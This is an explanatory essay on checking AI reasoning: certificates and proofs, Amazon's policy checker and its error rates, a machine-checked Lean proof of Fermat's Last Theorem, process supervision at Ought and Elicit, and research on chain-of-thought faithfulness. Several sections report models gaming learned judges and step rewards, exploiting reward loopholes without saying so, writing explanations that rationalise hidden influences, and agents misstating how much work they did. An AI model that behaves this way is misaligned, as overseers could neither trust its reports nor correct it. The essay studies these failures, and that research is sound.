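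The reasons for the rules still get lost. In Bouzinier and colleagues' account of how a team writes a rule, a geneticist asks to exclude variants with a population frequency above 1% because anything so common is unlikely to cause a rare disease. The finished code includes the 1% threshold and the evidence labels, but not the geneticist's reason. Bouzinier and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and report no error rates.

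### Checking every answer or proving the whole system

Chlipala uses compilers, the programs that translate code from one computer language to another, to explain two routes to assurance. A certifying compiler produces a certificate with every translation, which an independent checker uses to confirm that the translation kept the program's meaning. A certified compiler comes with a mathematical proof, made once, that it translates every program correctly.

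A certifying housing system would issue a derivation tree with each decision. A certified one would require a proof that, for every application, the software approves the claim exactly when the rules imply it. With that proof, the office would not need to check individual trees for reasoning errors, but it would still have to check payslips.

Showing that one answer is correct is often much easier than showing that a system never gives a wrong one. A proof about the whole system also has to be updated as the software changes. In *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture*, Krijnen, Swierstra and colleagues (2025) argue that developing a compiler and its proof together doesn't suit compilers that a community of programmers constantly changes, and they propose a certifying design instead.

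Even a certified system depends on unproved parts. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, usually runs on an operating system and processor that nobody has proved correct. It is still far more reliable in testing than ordinary compilers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, because the proof removed the largest source of errors.

The weakness of certifying systems is that a certificate can fail, which shows that the answer lacks support but not what the right answer is. The system can try again, but on a hard enough problem it could keep trying forever. A housing office can instead pass the claim to a caseworker. The delay is safe enough for most families, but not for one that is days from eviction.

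Some systems have no safe default. Chlipala's example is an aircraft that depends on constant clever decisions to stay up in difficult weather. If a certificate fails, the controller can't safely wait for a person or do nothing. Designers could prove a simple backup controller correct in advance and have the aircraft switch to it, but that helps only if the backup can handle the weather.

Chlipala therefore wants more systems whose structure rules out reasoning errors, and argues for a return to rule-based methods, sometimes combined with machine learning. That would remove faulty inferences, but it wouldn't supply an answer where the rules don't cover a case, so the problem of the missing default could return in another form.

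### A language model translates and a solver decides

Rule-based systems need facts in a fixed format, but applications arrive as letters, forms and payslips. People used to enter the facts by hand. Several current systems use a language model to extract them and ordinary software to make the decision.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies rule-based derivation to clinical guidelines. A language model reads a patient's record and fills in the conditions the guideline needs. A separate program then applies the guideline's rules, which the researchers finalized before testing. Where the guideline allows several options, a language model chooses among them. The rule program always takes the same path from the same conditions, but this guarantee doesn't cover the language model's reading of the record.

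Tudor and colleagues report on chatbots that similarly combine a language model with s(CASP), and on an extension called s(LAW) for legal rules that involve ambiguity or discretion. They advocate the approach and mostly describe what the systems can do, not how often the systems make errors.

The best-measured example is Automated Reasoning checks, a product Amazon sells to companies for checking a chatbot's answers against a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes its two stages. First, language models translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. Then three language models separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver (a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together) tests whether the conclusion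 follows from the premises and the policy. By default, the system approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the conclusion follows.

The worked example is a park that charges \$50, or \$37.50 in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a \$10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in multiples of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with \$35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot says no.

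The solver found a counterexample to the chatbot's answer, which two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted. The usual discount brings the fee to \$22.50, which becomes \$32.50 with the processing fee and \$35.75 with tax. With the smaller discount, the fee is \$38.125 including processing, but the visitor covers \$15 of that with credits that cost \$9 and pays the remaining \$23.125 in cash. The total is then \$32.125, or \$35.34 with tax. The counterexample is itself a certificate, since anyone can redo the sums without trusting the solver.

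### How often the hybrid is wrong

An and colleagues ran the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions. They created most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. The table compares Amazon's system with language models acting as judges and with LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

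| Method | Valid answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% |
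| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

The paper's headline figure is "soundness" above 99%. Soundness here means the share of all decisions that weren't wrong approvals, which is different from the soundness of a trace. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4%. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, as the paper more or less acknowledges when it says the measure rewards abstention. Byron Cook of Amazon, in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, says the product can verify accuracy "by up to 99%". A customer could easily take this to mean that 99% of approved answers are right. In the paper's test, 94.4% were right, so about one approval in eighteen was wrong.

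That figure also depends on how often the chatbot's answers are valid. In the test, about two-thirds were. If the system's error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong for a chatbot with 90% valid answers, and more than half would be wrong for one with 10%.

The comparison with the judges favors logic less than the headline result does. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the correct ones. The three judges had a somewhat higher share of wrong approvals (7.6% versus 5.6%) and passed more than twice as many valid answers. With only ten wrong approvals, some perhaps from the same question in different runs, the difference in shares could easily be chance.

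Amazon argues that a wrong approval does far more harm than an unnecessary referral. Its system can also return a counterexample, which a chatbot can use to correct its answer. On real business policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%, although the same system supplied the feedback and graded the answers. A better test used 14 questions that human annotators had judged unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's system had approved an answer to one of them, the three language-model judges had approved answers to nine, and each of the other methods had approved answers to all 14. This is good evidence that a chatbot revising its answers is less likely to get an unsupported one approved by the solver than by a language-model judge.

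### When the translation or the rules are wrong

The solver can't catch a mistake in its input. Suppose the housing rules count income before tax, and Ash's payslip shows 2,150 before tax and 1,800 after. If the language model picks out 1,800, the solver derives the approval correctly from the wrong number. Three translations help if the models make different mistakes, but they could all pick the same wrong line.

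Errors can also enter when the rules are translated. An and colleagues ran Ryanair's refund policy through the system. The policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned the general statement into a rule with no exceptions. That rule contradicted the one about denied boarding, and the system rejected a correct answer as impossible. The contradiction exposed this error, but a mistranslated limit that contradicts no other rule would produce no warning.

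People can repair such faults if they have time. After experts worked on the Ryanair rules for several hours, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 in a test of 62 answers, and the share of valid answers that the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the 62 answers were invalid, so zero wrong approvals is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15% on invalid answers. The experts had also used about two-thirds of the tests while making the corrections.

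Some faults are in the rules themselves, not in their translation. The policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who travels anyway can claim it, and no solver can settle that. Cook counts getting people to agree on rules and their interpretation among the field's main challenges, along with getting the translation right.

A checking program can also be flawed. Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model turn 164 pages of legal briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with links showing which arguments attack or support others, and then write a program to verify the map. The program, as printed, tests that every link connects two existing arguments. It also prints a message that the filing order is consistent, but it never tests the order, so the message would appear for any map. Bowers and Ludäscher do say that checking legal accuracy requires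 an expert.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of translation to a model's chain of thought, turning each step into logic and identifying the premises it relies on. Here too, a proof about the translated steps is only as reliable as the translation.

### Checking proofs of exact statements

Machine checking works best in mathematics, because people can state exactly what they want to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took more than a year to publish a correct version.

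In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proof follows Wiles's approach and is about 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem.

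The agents divided the work into 29,511 theorems, and the platform they used checked each one separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. The team then rebuilt everything as one project, which would have failed if the proof had contained a placeholder for a missing step or used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. One outside tool confirmed that the proved statement was the intended one and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. An independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

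Because the whole chain is checked, readers have to trust only the final statement, the standard definitions it uses, the axioms and the checkers, not Claude. The agents wrote some false intermediate statements, but those could only waste time, because a proof that relied on one would have failed the check. An odd intermediate definition couldn't weaken the result either, since the build also derives the version of the theorem in Mathlib, the community library of Lean proofs.

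A machine-checked proof is reliable only if the checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean, since fixed, allowed a nonsense proof of the same theorem to be marked as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, and the trick needed an extra axiom that Anthropic's build would have rejected.

Checking the proof was also much quicker than writing it, though a full rebuild still takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. The proof is hard to learn from, because the published files have no comments and Claude itself described them as not readable as mathematics. Clancey's complaint about MYCIN applies here on a huge scale, because every step follows but a reader gets little idea of why the theorem is true.

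The classification of finite simple groups was even harder for people to check. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. EMS Magazine (2026) quotes an estimate that the original proof filled 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. In 2026 the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version. The theorem's statement takes longer to check than Fermat's, because it names 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a mistake in defining any of them would change what the proof establishes.

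Definitions matter even more in a reference library. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom has also translated the Stacks Project, about 7,654 pages of connected results, into around 16 million lines of checked code. The library has no single final theorem to compare with the original, so someone has to confirm that each definition means what mathematicians intended.

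Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. This kind of check compares the software with a formal version of the law, so a person who knows the law still has to decide whether the formal version is right.

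## Splitting work into steps that people can inspect

Rule-based systems can't settle many questions, such as whether a clinical trial supports a treatment, because no set of rules covers them. Medical reviewers break that question into smaller ones that they can answer from the trial report, such as what the comparison group received and how many people dropped out. Software can work the same way if a language model answers each small question and a program records every answer.

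### Judging work before the results arrive

Ought, a non-profit AI research lab, argued for this design in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together until the final results score well. In a process-based system, every part has a job that people understand, and developers judge it by how well it does that job. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

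Ought's first reason for preferring process is that outcomes often arrive too late, as with the council's twenty-year housing forecast. If AI improves only where results come quickly, it will get better at persuasion and entertainment much faster than at policy or long-range planning.

Ought also worried about gaming. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and raising the measure may be easier for a capable system than doing good work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It could score well by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead score each action on its own merits, later changes in users' preferences do not raise the assistant's score. It could still score well by making a bad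 action look good to the person scoring it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun later founded Elicit, a company whose AI research assistant began at Ought. In 2023 Elicit described its aim as reaching good answers "by construction, not by accident". This requires a system to take valid steps, consider all the relevant sources and plausible arguments, and divide the problem along its natural lines. Elicit added that the reasoning a system shows must reflect what caused the answer, so it was asking for traces that are both sound and faithful.

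### One question about one trial

Ought gives the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person makes the question specific, searches for studies, and checks that each one had similar participants, is a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and has a low enough risk of bias. Only studies that pass every test go into the summary. If none pass, the person broadens the question and searches again.

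These questions split further. The risk of bias depends partly on whether the comparison group received a placebo, since people who know they are getting the real drug may behave differently. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, trace how a program made of language-model calls answered that question for one trial. The trial gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. This is a simplified version of the trace:

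| Step | What the step used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Which groups did the trial compare? | Paragraph 12, which the program ranked as most relevant | Azithromycin and placebo |
| 1b. What did each group receive? | The most relevant paragraphs for each group | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the antibiotic, in an identical bottle |
| 1c. Does either look like a placebo? | 1a and 1b | Yes |
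| 1d. Could participants tell which group they were in? | 1a and 1b | Yes |
| 1e. Was there a placebo, judging by the groups? | 1c and 1d | Unclear |
| 2a. Does this paragraph indicate a placebo? (asked of every paragraph) | For example, a paragraph stating that the bottles and labels were identical | Yes, for that paragraph |
| 2b. Was there a placebo, judging by the paragraphs? | All the answers from 2a | Yes |
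| 3. Was there a placebo? | 1e and 2b | Yes |

Fixed rules combine the answers. Step 1e returns "unclear" if participants could tell the groups apart, and otherwise repeats the answer from 1c. Step 2b returns "no" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo. Otherwise, it returns "yes" if any paragraph indicates that there was one. Step 3 returns "yes" if either route returns "yes" and the other doesn't contradict it.

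The final answer is right, but step 1d is wrong. The program had already recorded that the bottles were identical, and the paragraph in step 2a adds that the labels were too. A reviewer can see the conflict without knowing how the model works, and could repair the step by giving it the paragraph about labels. The mistake didn't change the final answer because step 3 doesn't count "unclear" as a contradiction.

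The combination rules deserve the same scrutiny. Under rule 2b, a single "no" overrides any number of "yes" answers. Some papers report one trial with a placebo and another without, and for those the program could give the wrong answer even if the model read every paragraph correctly.

This trace has an advantage over a model's written justification of its own answer. Reppert and colleagues point out that a chain of thought alone cannot confirm that the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. If one call produces an intermediate answer and the next call has nothing else to work from, the intermediate answer must have contributed to the result. That condition can fail if the model has memorized a well-known trial from its training data. The trace also shows only that the model output "yes" at step 1d, not why.

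### Finding the step that fails

Reppert and colleagues developed such programs iteratively, starting with a crude version in which one step finds the most relevant paragraph and another answers from it. They ran the program on papers for which people had already written the correct answers, traced each failure to a step, improved that step and ran the program again. To trace the failures, they built ICE, a viewer that displays the inputs and outputs of every call.

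On the placebo question, the crude version misclassified 14 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, but each time the search step missed the passage that showed this most clearly. The later version therefore checks every paragraph. The pattern was similar for adherence, meaning how well participants kept to their treatment. In 51 of 64 errors, the program reported that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and the search step caused all 51.

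The table compares the crude version with the best repaired version on test items that the team had held back during development.

| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence | 135 | 53% | 70% |
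| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The last row is encouraging because the team developed that method on medical trials and then applied it to a different field. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a simple keyword search for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task, though it scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

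The traces also showed that half of the placebo program contributed almost nothing, which an accuracy score of 98% would not have revealed. Whenever the route through the groups found a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell, and so returned "unclear". Nearly all of the improvement came from the route through the paragraphs.

Repairs reduced the number of missed passages on adherence from 51 to 18, but they also doubled the number of cases where the program described adherence when the paper hadn't mentioned it (from 6 to 12).

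The gains might be smaller with current models, which can read a whole paper at once. The model in the study could handle only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, fewer than most papers contain, and the splits helped mainly by getting around that limit.

A bigger problem for Ought's argument is that the developers always had the correct answers. They used these to find the faulty steps, which nobody can do with a twenty-year forecast. The study shows that inspectable steps make a system easier to repair when the answers are known, but not how well people can repair one by judging the steps alone.

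### Training a model on its steps

Process supervision can also shape the model itself. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared ways of training a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One version was trained to imitate full solutions written by people, and another was trained only on whether its final answers were right. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among correct answers, 11.4% of the imitating model's contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. For example, one outcome-trained solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days.

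These error rates are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only the faults that both raters saw lowers the rates to 4.8% and 7.9%.

Uesato and colleagues then trained a second model to score solutions and used it to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Contrary to their expectations, it made little difference whether this scorer learned from human judgements of each step or only from final answers. With the imitating model, faulty steps appeared in 3.5% of correct answers when the scorer had learned from step labels and 4.4% when it had learned from final answers. The outcome-trained scorer agreed with the human step labels more often than with the labels it had learned from (85% against 77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad steps can do more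 to improve the outcome.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. Their step-trained model solved 78% of a representative sample. They had about 800,000 step labels, while Uesato and colleagues had 9,856, which could explain the different result. The difficulty of the problems could also explain it, since solutions with right answers contain faulty steps much more often on competition problems than on grade-school ones.

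Many later developers kept the step scores but replaced the human labellers, who are slow and expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual replacement, a program that takes a partly finished solution, has a model complete it many times, and rates the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. This costs little, but it makes the step ratings depend on final answers again. A false step can get a high rating if the model usually corrects it later, or if the model has memorised the answer and will produce it regardless of the earlier steps.

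DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, abandoned learned scores for reasoning steps while developing its R1 model, released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and concluded that a model would inevitably learn to exploit a learned judge. The team instead rewarded R1-Zero, an early version, for correct final answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports similar exploitation of a separate learned judge, which scored helpfulness.

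Simpler step rewards have failed in the same way. *VTool-R1* (2025) trained models to use image tools and tried rewarding successful tool calls. The models learned to make calls that contributed nothing to their reasoning. When incorrect calls were penalised, the models stopped using the tools.

These failures weaken Ought's argument about gaming, because a step score is also a measure that a system can game. *VeriGate* (2026) accepts that learned step scores help identify which steps deserve credit, but advises against naive reliance on them as the main reward. (Training on the reasoning text may also make that text less informative.)

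Some current methods give the judge a narrower job. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared format. Such a check is hard to sway with persuasive wording, but it could confirm only that a step returned an amount of money, not that the step read the right line of a payslip. *PRO-Step* (2026) keeps a learned judge, which writes out its reasons and then assesses whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it.

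### Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, applied the idea of understandable steps to AI design in general. Conjecture wanted a chess AI, for example, to play well for the same reasons a good human player does. It used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing how. Designers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. A component could still contain a neural network, as long as it behaved like the human reasoning it stood in for and had no other hidden behavior.

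Conjecture wanted to keep a system's abilities within a roughly human range, where existing laws and institutions have a chance of working. As a test, it suggested that replacing the people in any scheme with emulations should not much change how the scheme behaves.

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details and presented no working system or measurements, so the proposal amounts to a set of design goals. Conjecture conceded that this route to general AI would be slower and that a malicious user could still cause harm. The hardest goal to meet is probably the ban on unannounced behaviour, because observing a component's inputs and outputs in a limited number of cases can't rule out such behaviour.

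Conjecture credited Ought, among others, with similar ideas. Elicit's product uses a more modest version, in which the steps are understandable but ordinary language models carry them out.

### Elicit's position in 2026

In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller says that current models learn from outcomes and not from process. In an informal experiment, Elicit asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When Elicit later asked how many they had analysed, models answered that they hadn't done them all, which someone who had read only the finished analysis wouldn't have known.

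Elicit responded by designing a small programming language in which a model writes a plan, such as screening a set of papers and then extracting data from each. Software then carries out the plan as written. Byun says this lets Elicit apply the same process to document 9,999 as to document 5. This guarantees that each step runs, but not that the model does it well.

Stuhlmüller also recommends checking which parts of a document a model opened. A model that never opened a paper's methods section has no basis for a conclusion that depends on the methods. Byun learned from ICE that reading a long trace from start to finish is an inefficient way to check it. Changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes, or looking for answers that contradict each other, often works better.

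Fixed stages also let Elicit measure where errors arise. In May 2026, Elicit reported figures for 994 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. It reported 95% recall for the search, 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extracting data. Errors can accumulate across the stages, but the search had the lowest figure, so it is probably the first stage to improve.

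Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) describes the company's work as turning tasks that are hard to verify into tasks that are easy to verify. AI has advanced fastest on tasks with a quick check, such as writing a program that reproduces another program's outputs. Elicit has concentrated on health economics, where analysts estimate whether a drug is worth its cost and cannot easily check how well they did. The company admits that this work is partly about persuading the authorities to pay for a drug, which fits awkwardly with its aim of improving reasoning.

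Planning remains harder. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, gives several reasons:

- Feedback is slow, so developers can't improve planning as they improve coding, by running software and seeing what happens.
- A promising plan isn't enough, because what matters is whether the planner weighed the relevant evidence and decided sensibly what else was worth finding out.
- Models don't seem to form a coherent picture of the situation.
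- A model may get better at planning its own long tasks without getting equally better at helping people plan theirs.

To illustrate the missing picture, Stuhlmüller describes a model that estimates a 30% chance that a clinical trial will fail. He says the model will change its estimate in response to almost any question beginning "have you considered", while an expert would usually have considered the point already. These are a practitioner's impressions, and Elicit sells tools for the problem it describes.

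Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* has 40 tasks based on reasoning failures in drug development. Elicit's agent scored 76.6%, ahead of the general-purpose models Claude Opus 5 (68.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (66.3%). However, Elicit designed the test, and its agent's lead depended on a step in which a second model criticises the first model's answer, using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first model rewrites it. In preliminary tests without that step, Elicit's agent did no better than the others. The result is therefore evidence that systematic criticism helps, but it provides little evidence about whether splitting tasks does.

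### What splitting can miss

Some judgements may not split neatly into steps. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, compares them to biology, where knowing which genes are active doesn't tell you what a tissue will do next. Stuhlmüller agrees that reducing a company's strategy to formally checkable parts would be very hard. He still sees value in partial checks, such as whether a strategy contradicts an earlier claim or whether two ways of splitting the question lead to the same conclusion. Those checks can expose mistakes in a finished plan, but they would make a poor training reward because the model would learn to exploit whatever they didn't cover.

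In its essay, Ought also replies that dividing up a task is itself a task that a system can perform and people can inspect. This helps when nobody knows the right division in advance, but it doesn't show that a good division always exists.

Even when a task can be split into steps, the final answer can be wrong although every step is correct. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning narrowed the gap.

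A medical case from BioDecisionBench shows how this can happen to people. Several studies found that cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day lived longer. A reviewer could confirm the treatment times, survival figures and arithmetic, and still reach the wrong conclusion. Patients who live near a hospital find it easier both to come in early and to get care in general. In one analysis, moving the cut-off for "early" from 3:48 pm to 3:18 pm made the effect disappear. A list of steps will look complete even if it omits questions about distance and cut-offs, so someone has to ask them.

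One remedy is to judge the whole output separately from its steps. *BioPRM* (2026) gives a verdict on each step of a laboratory protocol and another on the whole protocol. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) gives a completeness score to each medical problem in a doctor's note. In one example, the plan for a neck strain left out an MRI scan, and the completeness score was 0.11 out of 1. A step-by-step check could have missed the omission because there was no step to mark wrong.

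The remaining objection is that end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together for the best final result, may work better. Ought largely conceded this, writing that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure and that it had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. As the parts adapt to one another, they stop having separate meanings that people can inspect.

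Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist this pressure by having one part of the system propose changes and another reject any that left a component without a clear role. A commenter on Ought's post asked why operators would adopt such a rule when they could get better results without it. The commenter thought lower costs gave modular design a better chance, because many robot makers, for example, could share one vision network instead of each training their own. Another commenter pointed out that operators have their own reasons to worry about a system that scores well in training but misbehaves in new conditions.

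Stuhlmüller has more recently argued that language itself may favour inspectable steps. A slightly wrong word can still be rounded to the right one, so small errors needn't build up over a long chain of reasoning. They might in a model that passes raw numbers from step to step. He had expected models that reason without words to succeed more than they have.

Ought expected that after trouble with early advanced AI, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses if those systems were good enough by then. It never claimed that they would win everywhere. Market evidence so far gives this prediction only modest support. About 30% of the 20 largest drug companies have agreements with Elicit, which suggests that some organisations will pay for work they can inspect, but the models used for that work still come from outcome-based training.

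## Does a language model's written reasoning show what produced its answer?

When a program splits a task into separate calls, each recorded answer influences the next call, because that call has little other input. A single model that writes its reasoning and then answers is harder to interpret. It has access to the whole question throughout, so its answer may not depend on the reasoning it wrote.

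### What the text can do

A language model produces text one token at a time, taking in everything written so far before each one. Each token gets a limited amount of computation. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people do long division on paper, so the text contributes to the answer.

On easier problems, the written reasoning may accompany the answer without helping to produce it. A model can compare 1,800 with 2,000 without writing anything, so its account of the comparison can be accurate yet have no effect on the answer. The text may also rationalise an answer that something else determined, as in the housing office's rationalising system.

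There is also a mixed case, in which the written reasoning leads to the decision but something else influences what the model writes. Suppose the payslip shows 2,150 before tax, which is the figure that counts under the rules, and 1,800 after. The applicant's postcode inclines the model towards approval, so it writes that the income is 1,800, and the rest of the reasoning and the approval follow from that figure.

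Two interventions help to tell these cases apart:

| Role of the text | If someone replaces the text with dots | If someone hides the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes to the answer | Answer may change | Answer stays the same |
| Accompanies the answer | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Rationalises a decision based on postcode | Answer stays the same | Answer may change |
| Carries the postcode's influence | Answer may change | Answer may change |

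Real cases can be harder to classify. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a misleading hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. It proposes having the model rewrite its reasoning many times from different points to find the sentences through which the hint changes the answer.

Sometimes the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it, which a careful reader can at least see. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this as a main type of failure.

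### Adding a hint or altering the text

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2023. In one version, they gave models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose (A), but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. Turpin and colleagues concluded that such explanations are systematically unfaithful.

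In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead altered the chain of thought, for instance by replacing it with filler, and checked whether the answer changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models varied widely in how much they relied on their own text, and the reasoning of larger and more capable models seemed less faithful. This is likely because larger models can answer more of the questions without written reasoning.

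Neither test is conclusive. If the answer stays the same without the text, the model didn't need the text but may still have used it the first time. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to a strange input. The hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant.

These early studies used models that hadn't been specially trained to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two models that had, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. With more training on final answers, the rate rose at first but soon levelled off. The researchers also trained models in settings with a loophole that let them earn reward without doing the task properly. The models exploited the loophole but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning,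 even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can expose bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

Those rates were low, but earlier kinds of model did worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models name the cues they use significantly more often than non-reasoning models do.

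Such percentages also depend on what counts as a mention. In the version of the hint test in *Lie to Me* (2026), three language models decided whether the hint was a reason for the answer. A mention didn't count if the text brought up the hint only to dismiss it or check it independently.

### When a hint works without being named

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test itself. They argue that a written explanation has to leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but still reflect part of what produced the answer.

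Researchers tested three small models on three sets of reasoning questions, with hints pointing to a certain answer. The hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, the answer placed in the question's metadata, and black squares marking the answer. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the written reasoning failed the usual test of whether it shows what produced the answer.

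Zaman and Srivastava then took the texts that had failed and replaced each one with three dots. In many combinations the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one it changed 60% of the time. So a good share of these supposedly unfaithful texts had affected the answer.

They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the texts that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaging over questions,

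$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\right]$$

They measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the text the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the text the model wrote with it. In the housing example, measuring the indirect effect would mean hiding the postcode, keeping the sentence about an income of 1,800, and seeing how much more likely approval is than with the original text.

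For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three models and on all three question sets, even though none of the texts mentioned the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. The metadata hint, which gives the answer away, mostly worked directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the text. In a larger reasoning model, however, the text written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

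Zaman and Srivastava's remaining argument is weaker. When they let a model try repeatedly, the chance that at least one text named the professor hint rose to nearly 90% after 16 attempts for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as evidence that the model's reasoning involved the hint even when a single text left it out. But a model that names the hint in only 13% of its texts, independently each time, would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts. They reply that luck can't explain why extra attempts hardly helped with the other two hints in the small models, but it could if the chance of naming those hints was close to zero on each attempt. In any case, someone who reviews decisions normally gets only one text per decision.

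Even detecting a mention was difficult. The language model that judged the texts agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but mentions were rare. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on texts containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

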